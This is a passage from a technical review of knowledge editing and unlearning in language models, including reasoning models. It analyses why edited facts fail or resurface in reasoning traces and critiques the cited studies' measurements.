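Their own results suggest that edits change more than the opening. On Qwen, five of the six editors had rates between 25.9% and 30.8% for edits from two-step questions, far below 95.6%. This fits how an editor such as ROME works, since the matrix it changes returns the new value whenever the subject's name passes through that layer, including later in the response. If the forced opening showed what a perfect edit does, it would be odd for nearly every imperfect edit to do so much better.

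Some of this difference may come from the scoring. The unedited model is forced to state the new fact in every response, so it can refute it every time, whereas an edited model can choose the original option straight away, which doesn't count as a refutation. A fairer comparison would force the same opening on the edited models. If they then refuted the new fact as often as the unedited model, the edit would have contributed almost nothing beyond the first words of the response.

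There is also evidence that damage matters. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements on MQuAKE-T, whose edits reflect real-world changes that the models had often already learned in training. The table shows their results on Qwen for edits from two-step questions.

| Editor | Hop-wise accuracy | Self-refutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | – |
| MEMIT | 81.6% | 9.2% |
| EMMET | 76.7% | 17.3% |
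| AdaLoRA | 83.5% | 20.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 54.7% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 52.9% | 33.7% |

AlphaEdit and WISE left the model less accurate than it was with no edit, and they also had the highest self-refutation rates. These results are related, because an answer that ends with a refutation is usually wrong. Even so, an edit that supplies correct facts and lowers accuracy has done some harm. Li and colleagues take these cases as further evidence against overwriting in general, but MEMIT's self-refutation rate of 9.2% shows that the problem depends heavily on the method.

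An edit has to do more than make a model write the new fact. It also has to affect how the model continues, because the model can reject the new fact in the next sentence if the rest of its knowledge still supports the original. The forced opening doesn't show that overwriting a fact can never affect the continuation in this way.

### What the explanatory story does

Li and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps by putting a short news article in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the article from background information in Wikidata and invented a plausible cause for the change. For the ABBA edit, the article reports that an archivist has found the original master tapes among the belongings of ABBA's late sound engineer, and that the voices on them are ABBA's. With such articles, self-refutation fell to nearly zero for the edited models too.

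An article like this could work as evidence, much like the event descriptions that Liu and colleagues proposed. If the article reports that the Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome, the model can keep its facts about the tower in Paris as history and has less reason to reject the new fact.

The article could also work as an instruction to answer as if the new fact were true. The prompt now contains a document that answers the question, and instruction-tuned models usually answer from a document they are given. The articles also explicitly deny the original answer. They are generated with an instruction to present the new answer as the only truth, and a checking step rejects any article that doesn't explicitly refute the original one. A model that read "U2 did not perform this album" could stop answering "U2" because of that sentence, even if the story about the tapes had no effect.

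The experiment combines an assertion of the new fact, a denial of the original one and a cause. Li and colleagues' hypothesis is about the cause, but they did not test the cause separately. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt can work well without a cause. IKE gives the model the new fact and some demonstrations but no explanation, and the new answer still appeared in 93.2% of its responses after the subject's Wikipedia profile. Ma and colleagues used an older model and a different measure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

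Results with IKE also show that this acceptance can be shallow. When Ma and colleagues challenged the new answer, it appeared in 1.3% of responses, while the original appeared in 49.3%. The model had apparently been following the latest statement in the prompt. Nobody seems to have challenged a model in the same way after giving it one of the news articles. That would be a good test of whether the model accepts the article's claim or only follows it as an instruction.

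The distinction matters less if the story is used in training and absent when the user asks a question. CODE, Li and colleagues' editing method, trains a model to reason as it would with the article in its context. For edits from two-step questions, the self-refutation rate on Qwen was 5.8%, compared with 54.4% for a version trained without the articles. On Llama, the rates were 6.5% and 22.7%. This comparison is better evidence for the value of the articles than the forced opening is, because both versions are actual edits. But removing an article also removes its repeated assertions of the new fact and its denials of the original, so the comparison still can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Isolating it would require a version trained on articles that assert and deny the same facts but give no reason for the change.

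## Edits in models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers, which gives an edit many more chances to fail. Two studies have edited such models and examined their output, one by Ren and colleagues on a text-only model and one by Huang and colleagues on models that also take images. Both found low success rates for most editing methods, and both give examples of traces in which the model comes to reject the new fact. Neither study tested the same weights with and without a trace, so it is hard to tell whether training a model to reason makes it harder to edit.

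### One edit and one hundred edits

Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B using 100 items from ZsRE, a set of factual questions that researchers have adapted for editing. In the single-edit test, they made each edit separately and averaged the results. In the sequential test, they made all 100 edits one after another before asking the questions. The model wrote freely, up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, to check whether each answer matched the new fact. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 96% of a random sample of 250 cases.

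The most successful of the nine methods, SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), is a form of in-context editing and does not change the model's weights. It stores each new fact as text, retrieves the facts that seem most relevant to a question, filters them and puts the remaining ones in the prompt. In the table, "dependent" questions test portability.

| Method | Single: edited question | Single: paraphrase | Single: dependent | After 100: edited question | After 100: dependent |
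|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 4.4% | 3% | 4.4% |
| SCR | 85% | 84% | 41.9% | 90% | 45.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 8.9% | 46% | 7.6% |
| RECT | 37% | 35% | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 18.0% | 1% | 0% |
| MEND | 36% | 42% | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 31% | 3% | 4.0% | 38% | 4.0% |
| AdaLoRA | 18% | 15% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 8% | 5% | 2.6% | 2% | 2.5% |
| FT-L | 2% | 2% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |

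With only 100 items, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The single-edit scores of AlphaEdit, RECT, ROME and MEND on the edited question are therefore too close to rank, but SCR's lead is far too large to be chance. Results were similar on a second dataset of counterfactual edits about popular subjects, where ROME, AlphaEdit and MEND scored 30% to 32% and SCR scored 72%.

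The edited question is easier for SCR because the prompt contains the answer. The dependent questions are a better test, and SCR still did more than twice as well on them as any weight-editing method. Its main drawback is that it answers more slowly. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SCR took about 1.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for a model edited with AlphaEdit, although each AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds to make.

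Ren and colleagues also checked whether the edited models could still reason, using five sets of mathematics problems. The unedited model averaged 53.5%. After 10 edits with ROME it averaged 50.7%, and after 100 it solved nothing. MEND brought the score to zero within 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, the model averaged 53.9% after 10 edits and 53.1% after 100, so its mathematical ability was intact. (RECT's average of 45.1% after 10 edits may be too low. Its score on one competition, AMC, is identical to its score on another, AIME 2024, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

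Damage to the model probably explains only some of these failures. It explains ROME's collapse after 100 edits, because a model that can't do any mathematics probably can't use an edited fact either. But the model with 100 AlphaEdit edits reasoned as well as before and still gave the new fact less than half the time. Damage is also unlikely to explain ROME's 36% after a single edit, since even 10 edits barely affected the model's mathematics.

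### Four traces from failed edits

Ren and colleagues print four examples of failed edits in full. The table summarizes them.

| Question | New answer | What the model wrote in its trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was Eteocles's father? | Dagobert | It named Dagobert, made Eteocles a king of the Franks, and decided that Dagobert came later. | Clovis I |
| What is the name of Atreus's spouse? | Darius III | It named Darius III, made Atreus a Persian king, and then recalled that Atreus was Greek. | No verified spouse |
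| Which constellation is Tau Herculis in? | Hornax | It explained that Hornax is the Latin name for Hercules and also the name of the star. | Hercules |
| What is the name of Kanye West's child? | William Walker Scranton | It named William Walker, decided that he was a film character, and began to discuss the film. | Kanye West plays William Walker |

All four traces begin with the new answer or most of it, so the edits did change the first few tokens. The model abandoned the new answer later in each trace.

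Ren and colleagues describe edited reasoning models as falling back on outdated knowledge, but only the Tau Herculis example clearly ends with the original answer, and they classify it as a hallucination. In the Eteocles example, the answer Clovis I is neither the original one, Oedipus, who was Eteocles' father in Greek myth, nor the new one. Clovis was a Frankish king, like Dagobert, so the edit seems to have shifted the whole trace to Frankish history. In the Atreus example, the model recalled enough about the Greek king to reject Darius III, but it didn't name his wife in the myths. It also claimed to have checked historical records, which it had no means of doing.

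In the Eteocles and Atreus traces, therefore, the model refutes itself, but the original fact never returns. The edits are also absurd, and a model might contradict a plausible update less often. Ren and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurs, so the examples show only that these failures can happen.

### Comparison with an ordinary model

Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing works less well in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Their main example is AlphaEdit, which after sequential editing averaged 35.5% over the four standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 24.2% on the reasoning model. However, the ordinary model had received more than 1,000 edits and the reasoning model only 100, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. After 200 edits, the ordinary model still averaged about 45%.

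Single edits allow a closer comparison. The next table gives results for the two models, apparently on the same 100 questions. "R1 distill" is the reasoning model.

| Method | Edited question: Llama | Edited question: R1 distill | Paraphrase: Llama | Paraphrase: R1 distill | Dependent: Llama | Dependent: R1 distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 43% | 51% | 24% | 10% | 9% |
| ROME | 80% | 36% | 71% | 42% | 9% | 18% |
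| MEND | 18% | 36% | 26% | 42% | 12% | 15% |
| WISE | 3% | 8% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

AlphaEdit and ROME lost at least 40 points on the edited question, well beyond the margin of error. But MEND's score doubled, so the reasoning model was harder to edit with only some of the methods.

The reasoning model had no such loss on dependent questions. ROME's edits held half as often in it, but it answered twice as many dependent questions correctly. This may be because a written trace helps a model apply an edit that survives, as it did for ordinary models on MQuAKE. The numbers are small, though, and there was no gain with AlphaEdit. On a test of edits that describe events, such as the appointment of a new chief executive, AlphaEdit's scores on dependent questions were also nearly equal, at 14.6% for Llama and 14.3% for the reasoning model.

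Several differences between the two tests could explain part of the gap on the edited question:

- Llama could write at most 50 tokens, and the reasoning model could write 1,024. Ordinary models also take back new facts when they have room to continue, so a longer limit might have lowered Llama's scores.
- A trace that reached 1,024 tokens without an answer would presumably count as a failure. SCR's 85% suggests that most traces finished in time, but a trace that wavers probably runs longer.
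- AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings. On Llama, changing the strength of one penalty moved its single-edit score on the full dataset from 87% to 65%. Ren and colleagues report no similar search for the reasoning model.

Even with its worse setting, AlphaEdit scored higher on Llama than the 43% it scored on the reasoning model, so settings alone probably don't explain the gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on long contexts, but didn't test either idea. Their results show only that AlphaEdit and ROME did much worse on direct questions in this reasoning model than in one ordinary model of the same family and size.

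### Reasoning models that take images

Huang and colleagues edited Vision-R1 and two ordinary models of the same size, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and compared the results. A typical edit gives a false identity to the subject of a photograph. They built their benchmark, ReasonEdit-Bench, from an older collection, VLKEB. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove or rewrite questions that didn't fit their images, then to sort what remained into 1,623 normal cases and 1,070 conflict cases.

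A case counts as a conflict if the image contains text that names the original subject, such as a poster for *Apollo 13* when the edit calls the film *Primary Colors*. It also counts if the image shows the wrong kind of thing, such as a cartoon when the new answer is a real person. In a 5% sample, human checkers agreed with Gemini more than 95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues use four measures. A simple rule checks Schema Integrity, and Gemini judges the other three.

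| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Grounded Success | Answers that match the new fact and come from a trace that relies on it |
| Edit Independence | Responses to unrelated questions in which neither the trace nor the answer uses the edit |
| Schema Integrity | Outputs that keep the tags around the trace and the answer |
| Intermediate Entity Used | Multi-hop responses that use the new fact as an intermediate step |

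A companion measure, Used Visual Instead, counts multi-hop responses that rely on the image instead of the new fact.

On 200 edits, all six editing methods got near-perfect scores under teacher forcing, some of them 100%, while Grounded Success fell as low as 0%. On Vision-R1, the gap between the two scores ranged from 5.5 points for IKE in normal cases to about 99 points for WISE in conflict cases. On LLaVA-1.5, it stayed under 23 points. The gap can reflect broken text as well as rejection. Gemini classified 68% of Vision-R1's outputs after WISE edits as broken, so broken text may account for much of WISE's gap in conflict cases.

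Huang and colleagues group the failures into three modes and call the loss of the tags Structural Collapse. Fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE removed the tags from all of Vision-R1's outputs, and after GRACE only 0.5% kept them. LiveEdit, which stores edits in small added modules, preserved the tags in 53.9% of outputs, and IKE in 85.5%. Without a figure for unedited Vision-R1, we can't tell how much of IKE's shortfall comes from the edit.

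A model can lose the tags and still keep the edit. Fine-tuned Vision-R1 reached 68.7% Grounded Success in normal cases, even though none of its outputs had a valid trace and the measure requires one that relies on the new fact. Gemini must have accepted reasoning outside the tags, or perhaps answers with hardly any reasoning. Grounded Success may therefore be less strict for these methods than its definition suggests.

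Shallow Internalization is the failure of an edit to carry over to other questions about the same fact. On Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE scored 91.2% with the exact question used for the edit, 0.2% with a reworded question and 0.3% with a different photograph of the same subject. Qwen2.5-VL is not trained to reason, so this is a weakness of the method and has little to do with reasoning.

### Rejecting an edit because of the image

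The third mode, Cognitive Dissonance, comes closest to the resurfacing of an original fact. Huang and colleagues found that the traces usually go through three stages:

1. The model describes the image using what it already knows.
2. It acknowledges that the new fact contradicts this description.
3. It rejects the new fact and gives the original answer.

The next table shows Grounded Success when the question comes with a different photograph of the edited subject.

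| Method | LLaVA-1.5: normal | LLaVA-1.5: conflict | Qwen2.5-VL: normal | Qwen2.5-VL: conflict | Vision-R1: normal | Vision-R1: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.6% | 91.8% | 79.8% | 45.3% | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| LoRA | 90.3% | 85.1% | 92.4% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 43.2% |
| WISE | 89.2% | 75.8% | 49.7% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 7.2% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 92.3% | 23.7% | 6.1% | 57.2% | 10.8% |

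Huang and colleagues argue that this resistance is specific to models that can reason against an edit, because IKE worked so well on LLaVA-1.5. But Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning, accepted IKE's edits less often than Vision-R1 did, in both normal and conflict cases. LLaVA-1.5 is older and weaker, so it may follow the prompt more readily or recognize less in the images. The weight-editing results support their argument better, since fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE all did worse on Vision-R1 than on either ordinary model.

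The results also can't show how often a reasoning model would reject an edit from memory alone. In an ordinary text question, the original fact has to come from the model's weights. A film poster displays the original answer and stays in the model's input however long the trace becomes. A model that rejects *Primary Colors* after processing a poster with "Apollo 13" on it is taking the answer from the image.

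In other cases, the model combines the image with knowledge from training. For example, it may identify the UNAM library from a photograph that doesn't show the library's name. This can happen in normal cases too. A photograph of one actor paired with another actor's name would count as normal if it contained no text, but a model that recognized the face would still have a reason to reject the name. If the two sets of questions are otherwise similar, visible contradictions account for most of the fall from 57.2% to 10.8% for IKE on Vision-R1. The failures in normal cases could come from recognition, other stored knowledge or poor reasoning.

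Ren and colleagues' experiment used only text, so no image could contradict the new fact. SCR put the new fact in the prompt, and the reasoning model gave it 85% of the time, so the model reverted to the fact it remembered in at most 15% of cases. The models and prompts differ from those in the image experiments, but the contrast with IKE's 10.8% suggests that contradictory evidence in an image is much harder to override than a remembered fact.

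The original answer could return at even more points in a multi-hop question. With IKE, all three models used what the image showed rather than the edited fact in at least 98.8% of multi-hop responses. This included LLaVA-1.5, which had accepted almost every IKE edit when asked directly. A model not trained to reason can therefore repeat a new fact when asked for it but ignore it when the question needs another step.

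### Training a model to override the image

Huang and colleagues' own method, CRANE, trains a model to use whatever new fact appears in its prompt. It doesn't change the weights for each edit. A retrieval system compares the user's image with stored images and fetches the matching fact. The training has two phases:

1. The model learns from 6,000 example traces written by Gemini. In conflict cases, the traces acknowledge the contradiction and then follow the new fact. In unrelated cases, they recognize that the stored fact is irrelevant.
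2. Reinforcement learning compares eight responses to each prompt. It rewards a correct answer, intact tags and a suitable pattern of reasoning. In conflict cases, a trace earns the full reasoning reward if it contains a word such as "however" and refers to the new fact.

CRANE reached 90.5% Grounded Success in normal cases and 96.9% in conflict cases. Huang and colleagues credit the better conflict score to the reward for overriding the image, but a simpler explanation is that the retrieval system found the right fact more often in conflict cases (97.3%) than in normal cases (91.6%). These rates are almost the same as the success rates, so the model seems to have accepted the right fact nearly every time it was in the prompt, in both kinds of case.

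Reinforcement learning, the second phase, contributed little to this, because the example traces alone also gave 96.9% in conflict cases. It mainly taught the model to ignore irrelevant edits, raising Edit Independence for questions with images from 50.1% to 68.1%. Even then, an irrelevant fact affected the trace or the answer in almost a third of those questions.

In multi-hop conflict cases, CRANE used the new fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time, but only 40.8% of its final answers were correct. The model had learned to start from the new fact but was less reliable at the rest of the chain. Gemini models sorted the benchmark, wrote the example traces and judged the results, which creates some risk of circularity. MMEVOKE, a separate benchmark of news and Wikipedia images, was scored by text matching, without a judge. On that benchmark, CRANE answered 87.0% of questions correctly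 when given the right fact, up from 67.8% before training.

Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL rather than Vision-R1 because they expected Vision-R1's existing reasoning habits to conflict with the new training. CRANE therefore shows that an ordinary model can learn to write traces consistent with an edit, but not how to change the traces of a model that already reasons in its own way.

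### The same weights with thinking on and off

A hybrid model would allow a much cleaner comparison because the same weights can answer with or without a trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models reason between think tags before responding when thinking is on. When it is off, the software inserts an empty pair of tags at the start of the response, and the model has learned to answer directly after them.

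Researchers already use this switch to study other abilities. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies it to instruction following in Qwen3 models and looks for individual instructions that the model follows in one mode but not in the other. Researchers could test knowledge editing the same way, by asking the same questions in both modes after each edit, then counting the edits that thinking overturned and the edits that worked only with thinking. They would also need to try computing the edit in each mode, because an edit made for a direct answer might not suit the start of a trace.

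No published study seems to have run this test. Ren and colleagues edited Qwen3 14B to study the effect of model size, and ROME's single edits succeeded 68.5% of the time. They don't report which mode they used, and if they applied their 50-token limit for ordinary models, the model had no room for a normal trace. *ACE* (2025) edited Qwen3 8B to measure the effect on general abilities. The model scored 75.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after ROME edits and 83.3% after MEMIT edits. These scores can reveal damage to the model's abilities, but they don't measure whether a new fact survives a trace.

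*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often answered the original edit questions correctly but struggled to use the new facts in reasoning, especially when the evaluation called for a chain of thought. The edits were made in batches, so accumulated damage could explain part of the difficulty.

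Editing could also stop a hybrid model from thinking. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models fine-tuned to assign diagnosis codes no longer used their thinking process, even in thinking mode. This resembles the loss of tags in Vision-R1, although no images were involved. A test of edits in both modes would have to report how often the edited model still writes a trace, since an edit could appear to survive reasoning only because the model had stopped reasoning.

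## Why longer reasoning can bring an original fact back

A long reasoning trace could bring back an original fact in at least four ways. The model may use the edited fact many times, and it could revert to the original each time. It may also need the fact in contexts that the edit didn't cover. Writing at length may help it recall facts that a short answer would miss, including the original one. A reasoning model also corrects itself more often, which gives it more chances to reject the new fact. All four could happen in the same trace, but they lead to different predictions. Much of the evidence comes from unedited models.

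### More uses of the fact

Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" with probability 0.9 each time its reasoning needs the location of the Eiffel Tower. If the uses are independent, the probability that all n of them keep the edit is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ kept}) = 0.9^n$$

The probability that the edit holds every time is 0.59 for five uses of the fact and 0.12 for twenty, so an edit that looks reliable on a direct question would rarely hold throughout a long trace.

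Independence is doubtful, partly because some edits are more robust than others. If p is the probability that a given edit holds on one use, then averaging over many edits gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p^n] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

so differences between edits can only raise the share of traces that keep the new fact. Imagine that half of the edits always hold and the other half hold with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but 66% of traces would get through five uses and 51% through twenty.

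Each use of the fact in a trace also affects later ones, because the model's earlier text is part of its input. Once it has written "Rome", it can copy the word later, much as it would use a new fact from the prompt. It can copy "Paris" just as easily, so most of the risk may lie in the first use. But if a trace keeps adding details about the Champ de Mars, those details support Paris, and the risk per use could grow.

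If this explanation is right, resurfacing should depend on how many times the model uses the fact, not on how much text separates those uses. A test would record where each trace first reverts and check whether the risk stays constant from one use to the next. The nearest evidence from edited models comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that ROME's score dropped when they let the model write past the length of the target answer, but they varied the amount of text without counting uses. Ren and colleagues' four failed traces also fit, since they went wrong only partway through, but four examples of failure can't establish a rate.

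### Contexts the edit never covered

An edit like ROME's makes the new object o\* likely in the form

$$p(o^* \mid \text{random prefix},\ \text{edit prompt})$$

while a trace needs it to be likely in the form

$$p(o^* \mid \text{question},\ y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where the y's are tokens that the model wrote itself. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that success in the first form carries over to the second.

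If this mismatch causes reversion, the content of the context should matter more than the number of uses. A short passage full of facts about Paris could do more harm than a long neutral one. An edit fitted to the model's own reasoning should also hold better than one fitted to random snippets.

Researchers have tested parts of this on ordinary edited models. Some edits failed when Yang and colleagues put a short instruction before the question and when Ma and colleagues added Wikipedia profiles. The researchers supplied that text, whereas a model writes its own trace. This might make an edit less likely to fail, because the model can write "Rome" early on, or more likely to fail, because the model may write about the facts that conflict with the edit.

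Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, searched for a context that undoes edits. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Then, keeping the edited weights fixed, they used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that goes before the question. The training aimed to make the original answers likely again.

On 1,000 other edited facts, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction about 80% of the time. In one example, the edited model gave a player's position as midfielder without the prefix and as quarterback with it. For MEMIT edits, even a single-vector prefix restored more than half of the original predictions.

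A model can't write such vectors in a trace, because they may not match any words. But a prefix made of ordinary tokens still restored 49% of the original answers. This prefix also came from a search for text that would work, so the result shows that such contexts exist but doesn't show that reasoning models often produce them. The prefix changed only the context, and the models answered without a chain of thought, so an original fact can return without reasoning.

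### Recall of facts that direct answers miss

A prefix trained on some edits probably could not restore the original facts behind other edits unless the weights still held information about those facts. A chain of thought might also retrieve that information. The best evidence that reasoning helps recall comes from unedited models.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate what a model has stored from what it can produce on request. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight responses to every question. Their definitions are behavioural:

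- A model encodes a fact if it can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that comes just before it. The model may either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if it usually answers four separate questions about it correctly. Two ask for the object and two reverse the question to ask for the subject.

"Usually" means in more than half of the responses that a grader could mark right or wrong. Of the four models in the table, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have built-in thinking, while the other two wrote a chain of thought only because the prompt asked for one.

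| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

Thinking enabled GPT-5 and the other models with built-in thinking to recall 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. The share calculated from the same data is about a third for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for Gemma 3 27B. If recall is the main reason original facts return after editing, the problem should be worse in reasoning models than in ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt.

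Calderon and colleagues consider three mechanisms, illustrating them with the question of where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester).

1. Response diversity. Thinking makes the model's answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance.
2. Inference. The model works out the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there.
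3. Recall facilitation. Writing about the band's early days gives the model a context in which it can retrieve the stored answer.

To test for response diversity, they measured how consistently a model was right. If k of the eight responses to a question were correct, they set q = k/8 and estimated the chance of at least m correct responses in another eight:

$$P(K \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{8} \binom{8}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{8-j}$$

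They then counted the questions for which this chance exceeded one half. More varied answers should raise the count when m is small but not when m is close to eight. In most of the models with built-in thinking, thinking raised the count in both cases, so greater variety can't be the main cause. In the larger Gemma 3 models, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the count for small m but lowered it for large m, as expected if the answers became more varied.

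Inference is harder to separate from recall facilitation. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model did not encode, which suggests that it mostly retrieves stored answers. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer recall facilitation because their questions ask for single facts and need no complex deduction. This argument is weak, since their own example shows how a model could infer a single fact from two or three others.

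The right remedy depends on how the model recovers the original fact. Erasing what remains of the direct association could help if thinking retrieves a stored copy of "Paris", but it would do nothing if the model infers "Paris" from the Champ de Mars.

Calderon and colleagues' models had one stored answer to recall, but an edited model may have two, and reasoning could help it recall either. Better recall alone therefore doesn't imply that reasoning will hurt an edit. The KELE results with GPT-J fit this, since a chain of thought made both the new and original answers more common. Reasoning would hurt the edit overall only if the text it produced led to the original fact more readily than to the new one.

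Ma and colleagues put Wikipedia text about the subject before the edited prompt, which is close to running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test on an edited model. This brought back some of the original answers, so those facts were probably still stored. The next step would be to test whether reasoning brings back the original answers for those same edits without the Wikipedia text.

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when they had to answer unaided, but reversed questions were no harder when the right answer was among the options. An edited model may likewise give the original answer more easily when it is listed, which may help to explain why the multiple-choice probe raises self-refutation rates.

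### More self-correction

Reasoning models also revise their own statements more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,282 responses from 15 unedited models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-4o labelled each response for nine behaviours, and the three in the table were much more common in models trained to reason. The table shows ranges across the benchmarks.

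Lift measures how the presence of a behaviour b goes with correctness:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

| Behaviour | Thinking models | Comparison models | Lift in text models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 points |
| Testing alternative hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 points |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 points |

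These figures are shares of responses, not rates per sentence, so a much longer trace would be more likely to contain a correction even if the model were no more likely to make one in any given sentence. This difference hardly matters for an edit, since one correction is enough for the model to reject the edited fact.

On ordinary tasks, self-correction tends to accompany correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses from Qwen3 4B to each of 250 mathematics problems. In the version with thinking, responses that contained a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than other responses to the same problem. The difference was 8 points in the version without thinking. These are correlations, but problem difficulty can't explain them because the responses being compared answer the same problem.

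When a model rechecks its work in mathematics, the new calculation is usually correct. The same habit of self-correction could harm an edit such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", because almost everything else the model has learned about the tower conflicts with it, which makes the edit look like the error. This would also happen with a true update if the model had mostly learned the outdated version. Self-correction can also help an edit, if a trace begins with "Paris" and the model then changes it to "Rome".

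On this account, an edited model should state the new fact in its trace and then explicitly reject it, instead of switching to the original without comment. Edited models do this in the self-refutation tests and in two of Ren and colleagues' four traces. But neither Ren and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared the same edited model at different levels of self-correction, so it remains a guess that reasoning models lose edits because they correct themselves more.

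### What unlearning leaves in the trace

Unlearning provides similar evidence, because developers also want a forgotten fact to stay out of both the reasoning trace and the answer. A model may stop giving the forgotten answer but still write the information in its trace.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a benchmark from 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the answers together with reasoning traces that GPT-4o had written in the style of DeepSeek-R1. They then made the model forget some of the authors and checked its traces in two ways. GPT-4o rated each trace from 0 (forgotten) to 1 (fully retained), and a step-by-step score compared the new trace with the one from training:

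$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \max_j \; \text{sim}(c_i, \hat{c}_j)$$

Here c₁ to c_T are the steps of the training trace, ĉ_j is a step of the new trace, and sim measures the similarity between two steps. Matching steps individually detects a trace that contains the same information in a different order, which comparing whole texts can miss.

Methods that targeted only the answer left substantial forgotten content in the reasoning traces. But Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten answers could also return when they suppressed the trace, for example by forcing an empty pair of think tags. This counts against any simple claim that long reasoning brings facts back, and fits better with the idea that a weight change holds only in contexts like those used to make it.

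Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark to study hazardous knowledge that models had learned in ordinary training. Their baseline, RMU, makes a model forget by pushing its internal representations of the unwanted text towards random vectors. Their method, R²MU, does the same to its representations of reasoning traces and adds mathematical traces to preserve its reasoning ability.

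The language model o3-mini classified each trace as irrelevant content, relevant knowledge, correct elimination of a wrong option, or support for the right answer. Every category except the first counted as a leak. The table also includes two attempts to limit reasoning under RMU, one with empty think tags and one with a training penalty on words such as "wait" and "but".

| Method | Llama 8B distill: traces that leak | Llama 8B distill: right answers | Qwen 14B distill: traces that leak | Qwen 14B distill: right answers |
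|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 61.8% | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| RMU, empty think tags | 18.9% | 30.8% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| RMU, penalty | 19.6% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 30.9% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 30.7% |

After RMU, the models answered only slightly better than chance, which is 25% with four options, while a fifth to a third of their traces still counted as leaks. Guessing could produce many of these leaks, because a model that knew nothing and argued for a random option would support the right one a quarter of the time. Without the leak rate of a model that never learned the material, we can't tell how much knowledge RMU left behind.

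The near-zero leak rates for R²MU are also ambiguous. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) argue in *CiPO* that pushing traces towards random vectors can make a model write gibberish, which wouldn't contain the unlearned content. The penalty on "wait" and "but" barely changed the leak rate, which suggests that self-correction isn't the main way unlearned content returns. However, Wang and colleagues think the penalty covered contexts too short for such words to appear.

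Results also depend on how a question leads to the forgotten fact, and a multi-step question doesn't always make the fact easier to reach. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of multi-step question and measured forgetting as the proportional fall in accuracy. With NPO, a method that trains a model to disfavour the unwanted answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Some other methods showed the opposite pattern. With PALU, for example, accuracy fell by 21% on direct questions and by 79% on questions that eliminate alternatives.

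### The canary audit

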